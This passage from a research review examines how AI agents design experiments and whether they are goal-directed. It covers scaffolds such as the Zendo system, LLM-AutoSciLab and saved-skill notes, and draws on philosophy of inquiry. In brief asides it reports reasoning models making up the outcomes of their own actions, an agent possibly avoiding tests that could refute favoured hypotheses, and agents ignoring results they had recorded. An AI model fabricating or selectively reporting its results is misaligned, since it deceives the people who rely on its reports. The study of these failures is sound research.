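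5. GPT-4 Turbo suggests scenes that would support or contradict each rule, and the software builds the one with the highest expected information gain.

The weights approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give after all the results so far, starting from a prior that favours rules with fewer words. The method divides by the probability that the language model would propose the rule, so that a rule doesn't gain weight just because the model proposes it often. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning it uses a random sample of rules in place of the endless list of possible ones.

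Suppose the opening scene is one large red block and the pool holds four equally likely rules, "a block is red", "a block is large", "every block is red" and "every block is large". A small red block on its own would follow two of the rules and break the other two, so the expected information from building it is one bit. Adding a small red block to the large one would break only the last rule, so the expected information is 0.81 bits. The software would therefore build the small red block alone.

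The researchers kept the proposing and weighting the same and changed only how the system chose its scenes:

| Choice of scene | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked for a good experiment | 4.72 |
| Random | 5.84 |
| Highest expected information gain among GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions | 6.55 |

GPT-4 Turbo was clearly weak at choosing tests, since its own choices were worse than random ones. Its suggestions weren't especially good options for the software to choose from either. The score was also 6.55 when the software picked the best of ten random scenes instead. The improvement came from the software's calculation, which depended on having several rules to compare and code to predict what each one implied.

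The language model was good at proposing rules. The full system beat the human average of 5.26, while a language model playing alone scored 4.60. On a blicket machine with eight objects, the full system solved 7 of 20 tasks perfectly. A version that proposed rules from the whole record at once and then refined them solved 3, and the language model alone solved none.

These figures come from a version that discards a rule after one contradiction. Another version allows for rules that hold only most of the time, so a contradiction lowers a rule's weight without eliminating it. This version scored 5.35 at Zendo, close to the human average, and its errors were more like people's. Tolerating exceptions lowers accuracy here because the game's feedback is always right.

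### Finding laws with few experiments

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to find equations and causal graphs. A small language model suggests many candidate laws, and a larger one picks a main hypothesis and some rivals. The software then runs the experiment for which these hypotheses' predictions differ most.

After each experiment, the software fits the candidate laws to the data and refits them to random resamples of it. If the best-fitting law changes a lot from one resample to the next, the software keeps looking for experiments that distinguish between the candidate laws. Once the best-fitting law is stable, it switches to experiments that help estimate that law's constants more precisely.

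The main tests used GPT-4o-mini. They covered altered physical laws (NewtonBench), enzyme reactions with seven adjustable conditions, and small gene networks. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each method recovered the correct law or the exact graph:

| | Physical laws | Enzyme reactions | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6 | 35.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
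| GPT-4o-mini writing code | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian experiment design, no language model | 11.1 | 31.6 | – |

The gap between LLM-AutoSciLab and GPT-4o-mini alone could reflect both how the full system chooses experiments and its program that searches for equations to fit the data. A better test of the choice of experiments is to remove selection by disagreement and leave everything else in place. Kabra and colleagues report that this substantially reduced performance on all three sets of tasks.

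LLM-AutoSciLab's narrow lead over Bayesian design on enzyme reactions is less reliable than it looks, because the two methods apparently didn't attempt the same tasks. The percentages correspond to 20 correct laws out of 57 for LLM-AutoSciLab and 12 out of 38 for Bayesian design. The methods were about level on the easy and medium reactions, where LLM-AutoSciLab found 11 of 36 laws and Bayesian design found 12 of 35. The lead comes from the hard reactions, where LLM-AutoSciLab found 9 of 21 and Bayesian design seems to have attempted only three.

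Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, leaves even less to the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which only proposes laws. Other software fits their constants, weights them, chooses the experiments and makes the predictions. In the enzyme task, each law's weight is proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}/2}$, where BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

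Here $k$ is the number of fitted constants, $n$ is the number of measurements, and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. With 15 measurements, each additional constant divides a law's weight by $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. A law with one more constant than another therefore gets more weight only if its best fit makes the data more than about 3.9 times as likely.

Weights can only compare laws already on the list, so they can't reveal a missing one, like the fifth rule of the blicket machine. The software therefore also checks the leading law's prediction error. If the error is too large, the software prompts the language model for new laws. For one enzyme reaction, this happened after 6 and 15 experiments, and the second prompt produced a law that sharply reduced the error.

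Across the enzyme reactions, Model Discovery Agent reached a given accuracy with fewer experiments than LLM-AutoSciLab, which Murphy ran with the same language model. However, it began with nine standard enzyme mechanisms on its list, and nine of the benchmark's 57 reactions are standard mechanisms. If these are the same nine, its list included the correct mechanisms for those reactions before its first experiment. It also did worse in some cases. For a reaction whose rate follows a power of the concentration, it settled on a curve that levels off, with an error of 0.115, while LLM-AutoSciLab found a law close to the true one, with an error of 0.018.

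Another comparison helps separate the choice of experiments from the use of their results. Murphy gave GPT-5.6 Luna the data from the experiments that Model Discovery Agent had chosen and asked it to predict new outcomes directly. The agent's fitted models predicted better on enzymes, simulated diabetes patients and simulated neurons. Both had the same data, so the language model's difficulty was in predicting from it, as with the gene network logs. Murphy notes that the two methods didn't use equal amounts of computation. A language model that could write and run its own fitting code might close much of the gap.

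Good data and good hypotheses can still lead to poor predictions if the inference is wrong. In one simulated neuron, whose channels open and close at random, two versions of the software used the same experiments and the same list of proposed models. The prediction error was 0.38 for the version that allowed for this randomness and 7.41 for the one that didn't.

### Noticing that the rule has changed

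*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* tries to get an agent to expand its list of hypotheses through instructions alone, with no probability calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored a blicket machine with five objects. At first, the machine lit up for two of the objects together. After it had lit up three times, the rule changed without warning, for example so that a different object lit it alone. The agent had to report the new rule.

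The scaffold has two components, a context graph and a set of monitors. The context graph leads the agent through stages for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating the hypotheses and verifying the answer. For the monitors, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the recent messages and scores, for example, how strongly they suggest that a rule has stopped working. If that score is at least 6 out of 10, the scaffold adds a stage for investigating a rule change and notifies the agent.

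These are the results of 110 runs for each version, with an easy new rule:

| | Correct | Answered as soon as the rule changed | Correct if the agent kept testing after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 87% | 11% | 98% |
| Stages only | 77% | 22% | 99% |
| Stages and monitors | 89% | 9% | 98% |

An agent that answered immediately after the third light could not see that the rule had changed, so it was always wrong. The stages seem to have made such early answers more common, and the monitors reversed the effect. The full scaffold was therefore hardly better than no scaffold, with 98 correct answers compared with 96.

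The scaffold helped more when the new rule was harder and required three objects together. Among runs that continued past the change, the model solved all of them with the full scaffold and 80 per cent without it. In a further 200 runs with this rule, the stages improved the search for the new rule and accounted for 94 per cent of the gain among runs that continued past the change. The monitors mainly prevented the model from answering early.

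This division is somewhat uncertain because the researchers introduced the measure after noticing the early answers. The scaffold also affects which runs continue, so the division compares different selections of runs. More importantly, the designers had anticipated that the rule might change and wrote a monitor for that possibility, so the monitors did not produce a new kind of hypothesis.

They also wrote monitors for rules about the order of objects and for machines that work only some of the time, but these gave no reliable benefit. With a machine that lit 70 per cent of the time, all three versions were right in 73 to 77 per cent of runs. Alerting the agent to the possibility of chance was not enough, perhaps because it also had to judge how many repetitions it needed.

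### Skills saved from earlier experiments

Agents usually start each task without any record of how they solved the last one. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model read an agent's successful and failed attempts and write down reusable skills and common mistakes. The scaffold added these notes to the agent's prompt in later tasks instead of changing the model's weights, and the agent's new attempts led to better notes.

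The main test was Interphyre, a set of simulated physics puzzles. In its catapult level, the agent places a ball so that it falls on the catapult's arm and throws a second ball to a target. The agent can simulate a placement before committing to it. Knowing the laws of motion isn't enough, because tiny changes in the placement can send the second ball in a completely different direction.

In one puzzle, the target was at position 3.50. The agent followed a saved skill and dropped the first ball from a height of −0.5, which sent the second ball to 4.78. When the agent dropped the first ball from a height of 0, the second landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. Another saved skill was to try the midpoint after such a jump, so the agent tried −0.25. The second ball landed at 3.29, and the attempt succeeded.

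Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved these percentages of new puzzles on the two hardest levels:

| | Catapult | Pass the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments, no saved skills | 11 | 20 |
| Experiments with saved skills | 83 | 96 |

The agent with skills also needed fewer turns, averaging 12.5 instead of 23.1 on the catapult level. GPT-6 Astra improved too, reaching 100 and 76 per cent on the two levels, compared with 6 and 0 per cent for the base model.

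In a control on another level, the agent solved 50 per cent of puzzles with the right skills, 12 per cent with none, and 9 per cent with skills of similar length from the wrong level, so additional text alone does not explain the improvement. Saving whole attempts helped less than saving short lessons, with 63 per cent of puzzles solved on the catapult level. The unaided agent therefore lacked the step of drawing lessons from experience.

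It is less clear whether the agent learned to experiment better. Averaged over the two hardest levels, Sonnet with its saved skills but no feedback solved 19 per cent of puzzles, or 45 per cent with extended reasoning. When it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, it solved 90 per cent. The full set of simulation tools raised this to 91 per cent, so once the agent had the skills, a few tries worked nearly as well as detailed observation.

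Some saved skills also record facts about one device, such as which height gives the longest throw, while the advice to halve the interval after a sudden jump is more general. Skills from three easier levels raised success on the catapult level from 11 to 44 per cent, which is better evidence of a transferable method than the 83 per cent.

The same concern applies to the gains Chandra and colleagues report on DiscoverPhysics. In one world, Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the skills came from earlier attempts in that same world and may have contained much of the law the agent was supposed to discover.

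### Whether recorded beliefs guide the next test

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* adds record-keeping rather than a calculation. Its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives an agent tools for registering hypotheses, each with a probability of being true. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence and certifying that evidence as trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. One hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after new evidence, so the agent could declare it refuted.

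The researchers asked GPT-5.5 which crystal structures one simulation method favours in a family of compounds, and why. They compared the protocol with an agent that made and revised plans, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. With the protocol, evidence led directly to a belief update in 78 per cent of transitions.

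This contrast is partly a result of the method, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for updating a belief, and the software counted each use that changed a probability as an update. The comparison also doesn't report which agent gave better answers, so it shows that the protocol produces a fuller record but not that it improves the research.

The best evidence that the record guided the agent's actions comes from individual histories. On one task, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the electrons of certain metal atoms, then refuted it. It also refuted a refined version, then turned to a different part of the crystal. The researchers say that the recorded refutations redirected the search. That is plausible, but an agent that had seen the same results without recording any probabilities might have done the same.

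There are also signs that the agent didn't test some beliefs severely. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so they would end up supported unless later results lowered them below it. The agent may have judged them well, or it may have avoided tests that could refute them. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

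Researchers could test whether an agent uses its record by editing the record. If they swapped the probabilities of two hypotheses partway through a run, an agent that used the record should choose different experiments or notice the discrepancy. If it carried on as before, the record was not affecting its choices. This test is unnecessary for the Zendo system, because its software computes the next experiment directly from the hypothesis weights.

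Stated beliefs can also steer a search if software acts on them. AutoDiscovery, a system that explores hypotheses without a fixed question, treats a large shift in a language model's belief as a sign of discovery and rewards searches that produce one. The shift, called Bayesian surprise, is

$$S = \sum_h p(h \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h \mid y)}{p(h)}$$

If a model's probability for a hypothesis rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment is the average surprise over its possible outcomes.

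The measure depends on the starting belief being up to date. Suppose the system then tests the same hypothesis in different words. If the prompt omits the earlier finding, the model may again give a starting belief of 50 per cent, and the system will count the same discovery twice. If the prompt includes the finding and the model gives 90 per cent, a result that leaves the belief at 90 per cent counts as no surprise. Supplying relevant earlier findings should therefore make a search less likely to retest the same hypotheses.

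Overreacting to evidence would also distort the reward. If a model moves from 50 to 80 per cent when the evidence justifies only 67, its surprise score is 0.28 bits instead of 0.08. Even an accurate score measures only what is new to the model, and specialists may have known it for years.

### Better systems and better models

In the Zendo study, the full system experimented better than people on average, but GPT-4 Turbo chose worse tests than chance when asked to choose for itself, so the system's success isn't evidence that the model can experiment well on its own. LLM-AutoSciLab and Model Discovery Agent also show what a language model can contribute when other software handles much of the inquiry. Ríos-García and colleagues' estimate that scaffolds explained 1.5 per cent of the variance doesn't conflict with these results, because their two simple scaffolds didn't handle any of the inquiry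 for the model.

The blicket and Interphyre agents are intermediate cases, because the language model still chose its own tests. The prompts brought out abilities that the model already had, like the counterexample instructions in the number game and the consistency check in CausaLab. But without the skills saved in its notes, Sonnet solved only 11 per cent of the catapult puzzles, so the model itself had not improved.

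A change must last after the scaffold is removed to show that the model itself inquires better. The strongest evidence is still Jhaveri and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which kept its gains under plain instructions. Chandra and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on two Interphyre levels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour successful attempts. The trained model solved 20 per cent of puzzles on one level and 6 per cent on the other, compared with 23 and 12 per cent for the untrained model with saved skills and the same number of practice attempts. It caught up with more practice. They measured only solved puzzles, so the model may have learned where to place the ball rather than how to find out where it should go.

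Researchers could test whether training instils a habit of inquiry by training a model on experiments that software chose for their expected information gain, then removing the software and the special instructions. To pass, the model would have to choose experiments that distinguish between hypotheses in tasks with different content and format, and base its later claims on the results. Comparing it with a second model, trained on the same tasks but with randomly chosen experiments, would show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the tasks.

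The new tasks should also include some where the evidence already settles the question. A model that had learned only a routine, like the network that copied an expert's fixed sequence of interventions, would keep testing anyway.

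## What experimental skill shows about goal-directedness

Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions by checking whether the behaviour depends on its outcome. In one test, called devaluation, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat its fill, and then return it to the lever. The rat was pressing for the food if it now stops, and out of habit if it continues. A research agent that keeps experimenting after the evidence has settled the question resembles the rat that keeps pressing.

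The comparison is only a start, because people disagree about what having a goal requires. Some look only at whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour, while others look at whether the agent makes full use of its abilities. The most demanding view is that an agent must treat a question as unsettled and want the answer.

### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They compare two ways of predicting a system's choices, one that assumes it is pursuing a certain goal and one that assumes it is choosing at random. For a single choice among $n$ options, the goal-directedness of behaviour $\pi$ towards a goal $U$ is

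$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $s$ is what the system observes and $d$ is the option it takes. Each $\pi'$ is a prediction of how something pursuing $U$ would behave at a given level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. A mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse moving at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

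On this measure, achieving a goal is little evidence of pursuing it if almost any behaviour would have achieved it. MacDermott and colleagues also say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative, because some goal will fit any fixed behaviour perfectly. An agent's research report therefore can't show on its own that the agent was trying to discover something. A match between the law it states and the hidden law of a simulated world is better evidence, because the match depends on the world as well as on the agent. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra was pursuing accurate predictions in SciGame, because an observer who assumed so would have correctly expected it to succeed with altered laws.

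Identifying which goal an agent has is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and that such distinctions can go on indefinitely. They conclude that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively and can measure only how well a chosen model fits the system.

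A researcher can still compare two goals by running a discriminating experiment on the agent itself, using a case where the goals call for different behaviour. In SciGame, an agent that wanted only accurate predictions could stop at a polynomial that fitted the data, while one that wanted the law would keep looking. Astra's formulas hardly ever matched the altered classic laws exactly, so the goal of accurate prediction fits its behaviour better.

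Sometimes an agent's behaviour can't show whether it is pursuing a goal or only a step needed to reach another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect its target only through some intermediate state, the system will look at least as directed towards that state as towards the target. By similar reasoning, an agent that can get a high score only by discovering the law will seem to have that discovery as its goal, even if it is pursuing only the score.

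### Holding a question open

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that behaviour alone does not establish that someone is inquiring. A detective and a trash collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only she picks them up to find out. Friedman describes inquirers as being in a state of mind directed at a question and aimed at knowing the answer, which roughly means they want to know it. They are also at least somewhat sensitive to information that bears on the question, even when they are not actively pursuing an answer.

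Friedman also argues that anyone inquiring into a question suspends judgement on it. Suspending judgement means taking a neutral attitude that leaves the question open, which is more than lacking a belief about the answer, since even a rock lacks beliefs. She adds that something is wrong with inquiring into what one already knows, as when someone temporarily forgets that their keys are in their tennis bag and wonders where they are.

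Other philosophers dispute how closely suspending judgement and inquiring are connected. *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* (2019) objects that someone can be agnostic about a question for lack of evidence and still decide not to inquire into it. Critics have also described people who seem to inquire without being neutral about the answer. Flamini argues in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality* that it is debatable whether those cases show that someone can inquire without being neutral.

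Researchers can test parts of this standard, such as whether an agent leaves a question open when it can't answer it, without settling whether the agent wants anything. Gogleva and colleagues gave models a full log from a gene network and asked them to choose between two possible faults or reply that the evidence left the matter undetermined. Only 1 of 301 answers was "undetermined", although two of the seven models did about as well as guessing. The log contained a decisive result, so "undetermined" was incorrect, but a model that couldn't interpret the log had good reason to give that answer. The agents in Zhang and Li's biology tests were more willing to say that the data were insufficient when the relevant evidence was missing. Language models may be better at recognising that data are missing than that they have failed to understand the data they have.

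### Measuring unused ability

An agent can want an answer and lack the skill to find it, so success and failure are poor measures of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They compare a model's average result with the result it would get by using its abilities fully, and with the result of acting at random:

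$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

The information-gathering task is a simple experiment. The agent receives three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block repeatedly, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. If two blocks are 9 and 9.5 centimetres tall, measuring each of them once identifies the taller one about 65 per cent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each raises this to about 87 per cent.

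In a separate task, the same model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors there to simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured just as carefully when building a tower. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16. The model scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the improvement it was capable of. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its actual towers are as tall as its simulated ones.

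The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had something to build, and the greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Most models also failed to choose the best blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, and may have done so. On a harder version of the task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The models ranked in roughly the same order on planning and carrying out a plan, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

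Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when urged to "really go for it" and somewhat worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues say that even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what it could do. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model was close to fully goal-directed.

A low score shows only that a model did not fully pursue the goal in its prompt. The researchers acknowledge that developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing that aim very well. The method also requires the model to understand how the smaller tasks fit into the larger one. The results are old, and they exclude reasoning models, which often made up the outcomes of their own actions.

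### Lack of ability and lack of direction

An agent may give a wrong answer because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the abilities it has, and different experiments detect these problems. To test for a lack of ability, a researcher supplies the step that seems to be missing and checks whether the agent then succeeds. To test for a lack of goal-directedness, a researcher first shows that the agent can do the step on its own, then checks whether it does so in the full task. A reminder alone, or an experiment that takes less effort, should help an agent that lacks goal-directedness but not one that lacks the ability.

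The models had difficulty with predictions in the gene networks mostly because they lacked the ability to make them. Gogleva and colleagues assigned each model a hypothesis, showed it a result that refuted the hypothesis, and supplied the output predicted for each possible fault. All seven models rejected the hypothesis in at least 94 per cent of cases. Because they did this once they had the predictions, urging them to try harder would probably have done little.

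However, different models can reach a wrong diagnosis for different reasons. These are the figures for two of the models on all 60 networks:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experiment budget used | 84% | 28% |
| Share of genes tested | 100% | 26% |
| Sessions in which it never tested the true cause | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Correct diagnoses | 53% | 7% |

Opus tested every gene and still got nearly half of the diagnoses wrong, which suggests a lack of ability. GPT-4o usually stopped with most of its budget unused and most of the genes untested, and it diagnosed much better when the researchers gave it fuller logs. This looks more like a lack of goal-directedness, since GPT-4o could have run more experiments. But it may have been unable to plan a systematic search. Researchers could check by asking it to write a plan before the session. If it wrote a good plan and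 then didn't follow it, poor planning could not explain the failure.

An unspent budget is also ambiguous because an agent that is wrongly sure of its answer has no reason to continue. GPT-5-mini's unused interventions in CausaLab may reflect overconfidence, an error in weighing evidence and so a lack of ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single measurements are a clearer sign of a lack of direction, because the model had written that it needed more. GPT-5-mini also improved when Yang and colleagues had it check its hypothesis against data it already had, so it probably had some ability it wasn't using.

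An agent also seems to lack direction when it understands a result and then ignores it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that a molecule was not an isopropyl ester and then submitted the ester as its answer. However, an agent that has to submit something may give a refuted answer because it can't think of a better one. To rule this out, researchers would have to let the agent leave the question open without penalty.

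In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes drawn in text. They used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct where the model represented itself and the goal. The reconstructed map was coarse, but the model's moves broadly agreed with it. A move that is wrong on the real map may be sensible on the model's own map, which would mean the model is still heading for the goal but has a false belief about the maze. A similar probe might show whether a research agent registers that a result contradicts its hypothesis.

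The mazes were fully visible because Arghal and colleagues had found that even leading models did poorly in partly hidden ones, often going back over the same ground. This made it hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of direction. The same difficulty matters for research agents, because nearly all research also takes place with some information hidden.

### Repairing without explaining

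Every model repaired more gene networks than it diagnosed, although the task called for both. This gap alone doesn't show whether the agents pursued a repair more strongly than an explanation, because the simple program that blocked each gene once had the same gap and had no preference for either.

The agents' choice of experiments is better evidence of their goals. An agent aiming only for a repair can stop once it finds one, while an agent aiming for an explanation may still have to run an experiment that distinguishes between possible faults. The language models only slightly preferred such experiments. This could be because explanation was a weak goal for them, or because they couldn't identify these experiments, which requires predicting what each fault would do.

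Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking some agents for only a repair, some for only a diagnosis, and some for both. If all of them ran the same experiments, the request for a diagnosis would not be affecting their choices. The researchers could also give the agents the predicted outputs as they worked. If an agent still skipped the experiments that would settle the diagnosis, it would be showing a lack of direction, because it would no longer need to predict the outputs itself.

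### Goals worked out during play

Most of the experiments state the agent's goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues measured only goals of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is the main exception. ARC Prize lists goal-setting as one of the abilities the games test, meaning the player has to identify a state worth reaching with only occasional rewards as a guide. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score with its memory features, which shows that it can do this very well.

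An agent can work out what a game rewards without having a goal of its own, though. Someone who joins an unfamiliar card game without hearing the rules has to discover what counts as winning, but the other players have already settled that the point is to win. Similarly, an agent in ARC-AGI-3 discovers a specific goal that serves a more general one it already had from its developers or scaffold.

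Agents can also pursue something because it looks like a goal. In one of Arghal and colleagues' mazes, GPT-OSS-20B needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Its behaviour depended partly on what keys are usually for. The models that treated an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game as Breakout made a similar mistake.

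Devaluation would be a useful test here. Halfway through a game, researchers could change what completes a level without telling the agent. An agent trying to complete levels should abandon the old target once reaching it no longer works, while one that had only learned a routine would keep returning to it.

### The case that agents only reproduce the form of research

A sceptic can explain much of this behaviour without assuming that the agent has a goal of finding things out, or even that it keeps track of whether its experiments bear on the question. Scientific papers state a question, propose a hypothesis, describe experiments and draw a conclusion, and they leave out most of the dead ends. Language models have learned from an enormous number of these papers, and on this account a research agent is continuing a document of the same kind. It runs experiments because such documents contain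 experiments, and it stops when the document has reached a normal length and there is something to conclude. It treats the results of its tool calls as more text to continue from. Its experiments are often sensible because the researchers it learned from usually chose sensible ones.

Some critics deny that language models have goals of their own. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hong, Levine and Dragan that language models did not pursue any goal on their own in conversation. They also raise the possibility that language models are not best understood as agents, citing a 2025 article in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that describes large models as cultural and social technologies.

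The deflationary account explains several findings well. Language models seldom propose null hypotheses, just as researchers seldom write papers to show that nothing happens. In CausaLab, agents ran similar numbers of experiments in successful and failed runs, as they would if they stopped out of habit rather than because of the evidence. Agents in Eulig's study gave plausible physical explanations that were inconsistent with their own numbers. The best example is probably the two NeurIPS projects, where the agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and left much of their budget unused.

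Other findings don't fit the idea that agents only imitate the form of research. GPT-6 Astra must have used its experimental results to find formulas for SciGame's altered laws, because the usual form of a paper could not have supplied them. In the biology tests, agents nearly always followed reversed data once codes had replaced the gene names, although the form of the task was the same. Astra also learned to play ARC-AGI-3's games efficiently, though they have no research report to imitate.

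A defender of the imitation account could reply that a good enough imitation of research would include using the results. That may be true, but the account then no longer predicts that agents will ignore evidence or stop at the wrong time. It becomes a claim that the agent doesn't care about the answer, which no score can test. As an account of behaviour, it fits older models and open-ended projects much better than the newest models in simulated worlds.

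A direct test would vary how soon the evidence settles the question while keeping the instructions and experiment budget the same. An agent following a set routine should stop at about the same point each time, while one pursuing an answer should stop sooner when an early result is decisive. Researchers could also give the agent the answer halfway through, from a source it has reason to trust. If it understood the answer and carried on as before, either it was never inquiring or it was inquiring into something it already knew, which Friedman considers inappropriate.

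### Whether the goal belongs to the model or the system

A goal may belong to a model and its scaffold combined but to neither alone. The Zendo system experiments as though its goal were to learn the rule, but it needs the language model to propose hypotheses and the software to choose good experiments.

Memory raises the same issue. By Friedman's standard, an agent has to keep a question open over time, which it can hardly do if its scaffold discards the reasoning in which it raised the question. ARC Prize describes Astra's results in the runs where it could write code as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", a description that also fits any long investigation by an agent.

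The behavioural standard applies to a whole system as easily as to a model, because an observer can predict the behaviour of either. To apply the capability-relative standard, we have to decide whether to count the abilities of the model or those of the whole system. Suppose a scaffold includes a program that works out what each hypothesis implies, but the model never uses it. The model on its own may be doing all it can, but the system is leaving an ability unused, so it should get a lower score.

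If a model keeps a habit of inquiry when its scaffold changes, the habit belongs to the model. The gains of Jhaveri and colleagues' fine-tuned model seem to belong to the model in this way. Everitt and colleagues' stable ranking of models also suggests a property of the models, although they tested all of them without added scaffolds and in the same blocks world.

Groups of agents are harder to analyse. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, nobody can measure one mouse's goal-directedness in isolation, and the calculation for both quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying goal-directedness as something that emerges from the interaction. That suits a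 system like Co-Scientist, where the group can search for a true explanation even if no single agent pursues one.

### Whether human scientists would pass

People would fail some of these tests too. Most of Wason's participants announced a wrong rule first, but nobody would conclude that they weren't trying to find the right one. Someone with confirmation bias is still looking for an answer, but looks for it in a flawed way. An agent's preference for positive tests is therefore poor evidence that it has no goal.

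Human scientists would easily meet the behavioural standard, because assuming that they want to answer their questions predicts much of what they do. But they would often fall short of the capability-relative standard. Many of Wason's participants, for example, announced a rule after only a few tests, although they could have run more. Everitt and colleagues note that people and animals always weigh the task at hand against background goals such as saving energy.

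Friedman developed her standard with people in mind, but even so it might exclude some scientists. A scientist who is already convinced of a theory and runs an experiment only to persuade colleagues does not seem to be suspending judgement, so on Friedman's account the scientist is either not inquiring into the theory or is in conflict with herself. Anyone who thinks the scientist is plainly inquiring has a reason to doubt the account, and should be equally reluctant to use it against an agent that starts with a favourite hypothesis.

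Most of the evidence that scientists care about their questions comes from what they do outside any single test, such as returning to a problem the next day, looking for funding, and arguing about it with colleagues. Most agents work only for the length of one task, so they leave no such record. It would be fairer to compare them with people in the same position, such as the players who provided the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, who were also working on someone else's problem and received $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed.

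The agents in the alphaXiv trial left the longest record, and some of them publicly corrected claims they had already posted. Researchers could test whether such agents remain ready to revisit a question after the task ends by giving them unrelated work whose materials include a result that contradicts one of their earlier conclusions. An agent that noticed the contradiction and returned to the old question without being asked would show the sensitivity that Friedman describes.
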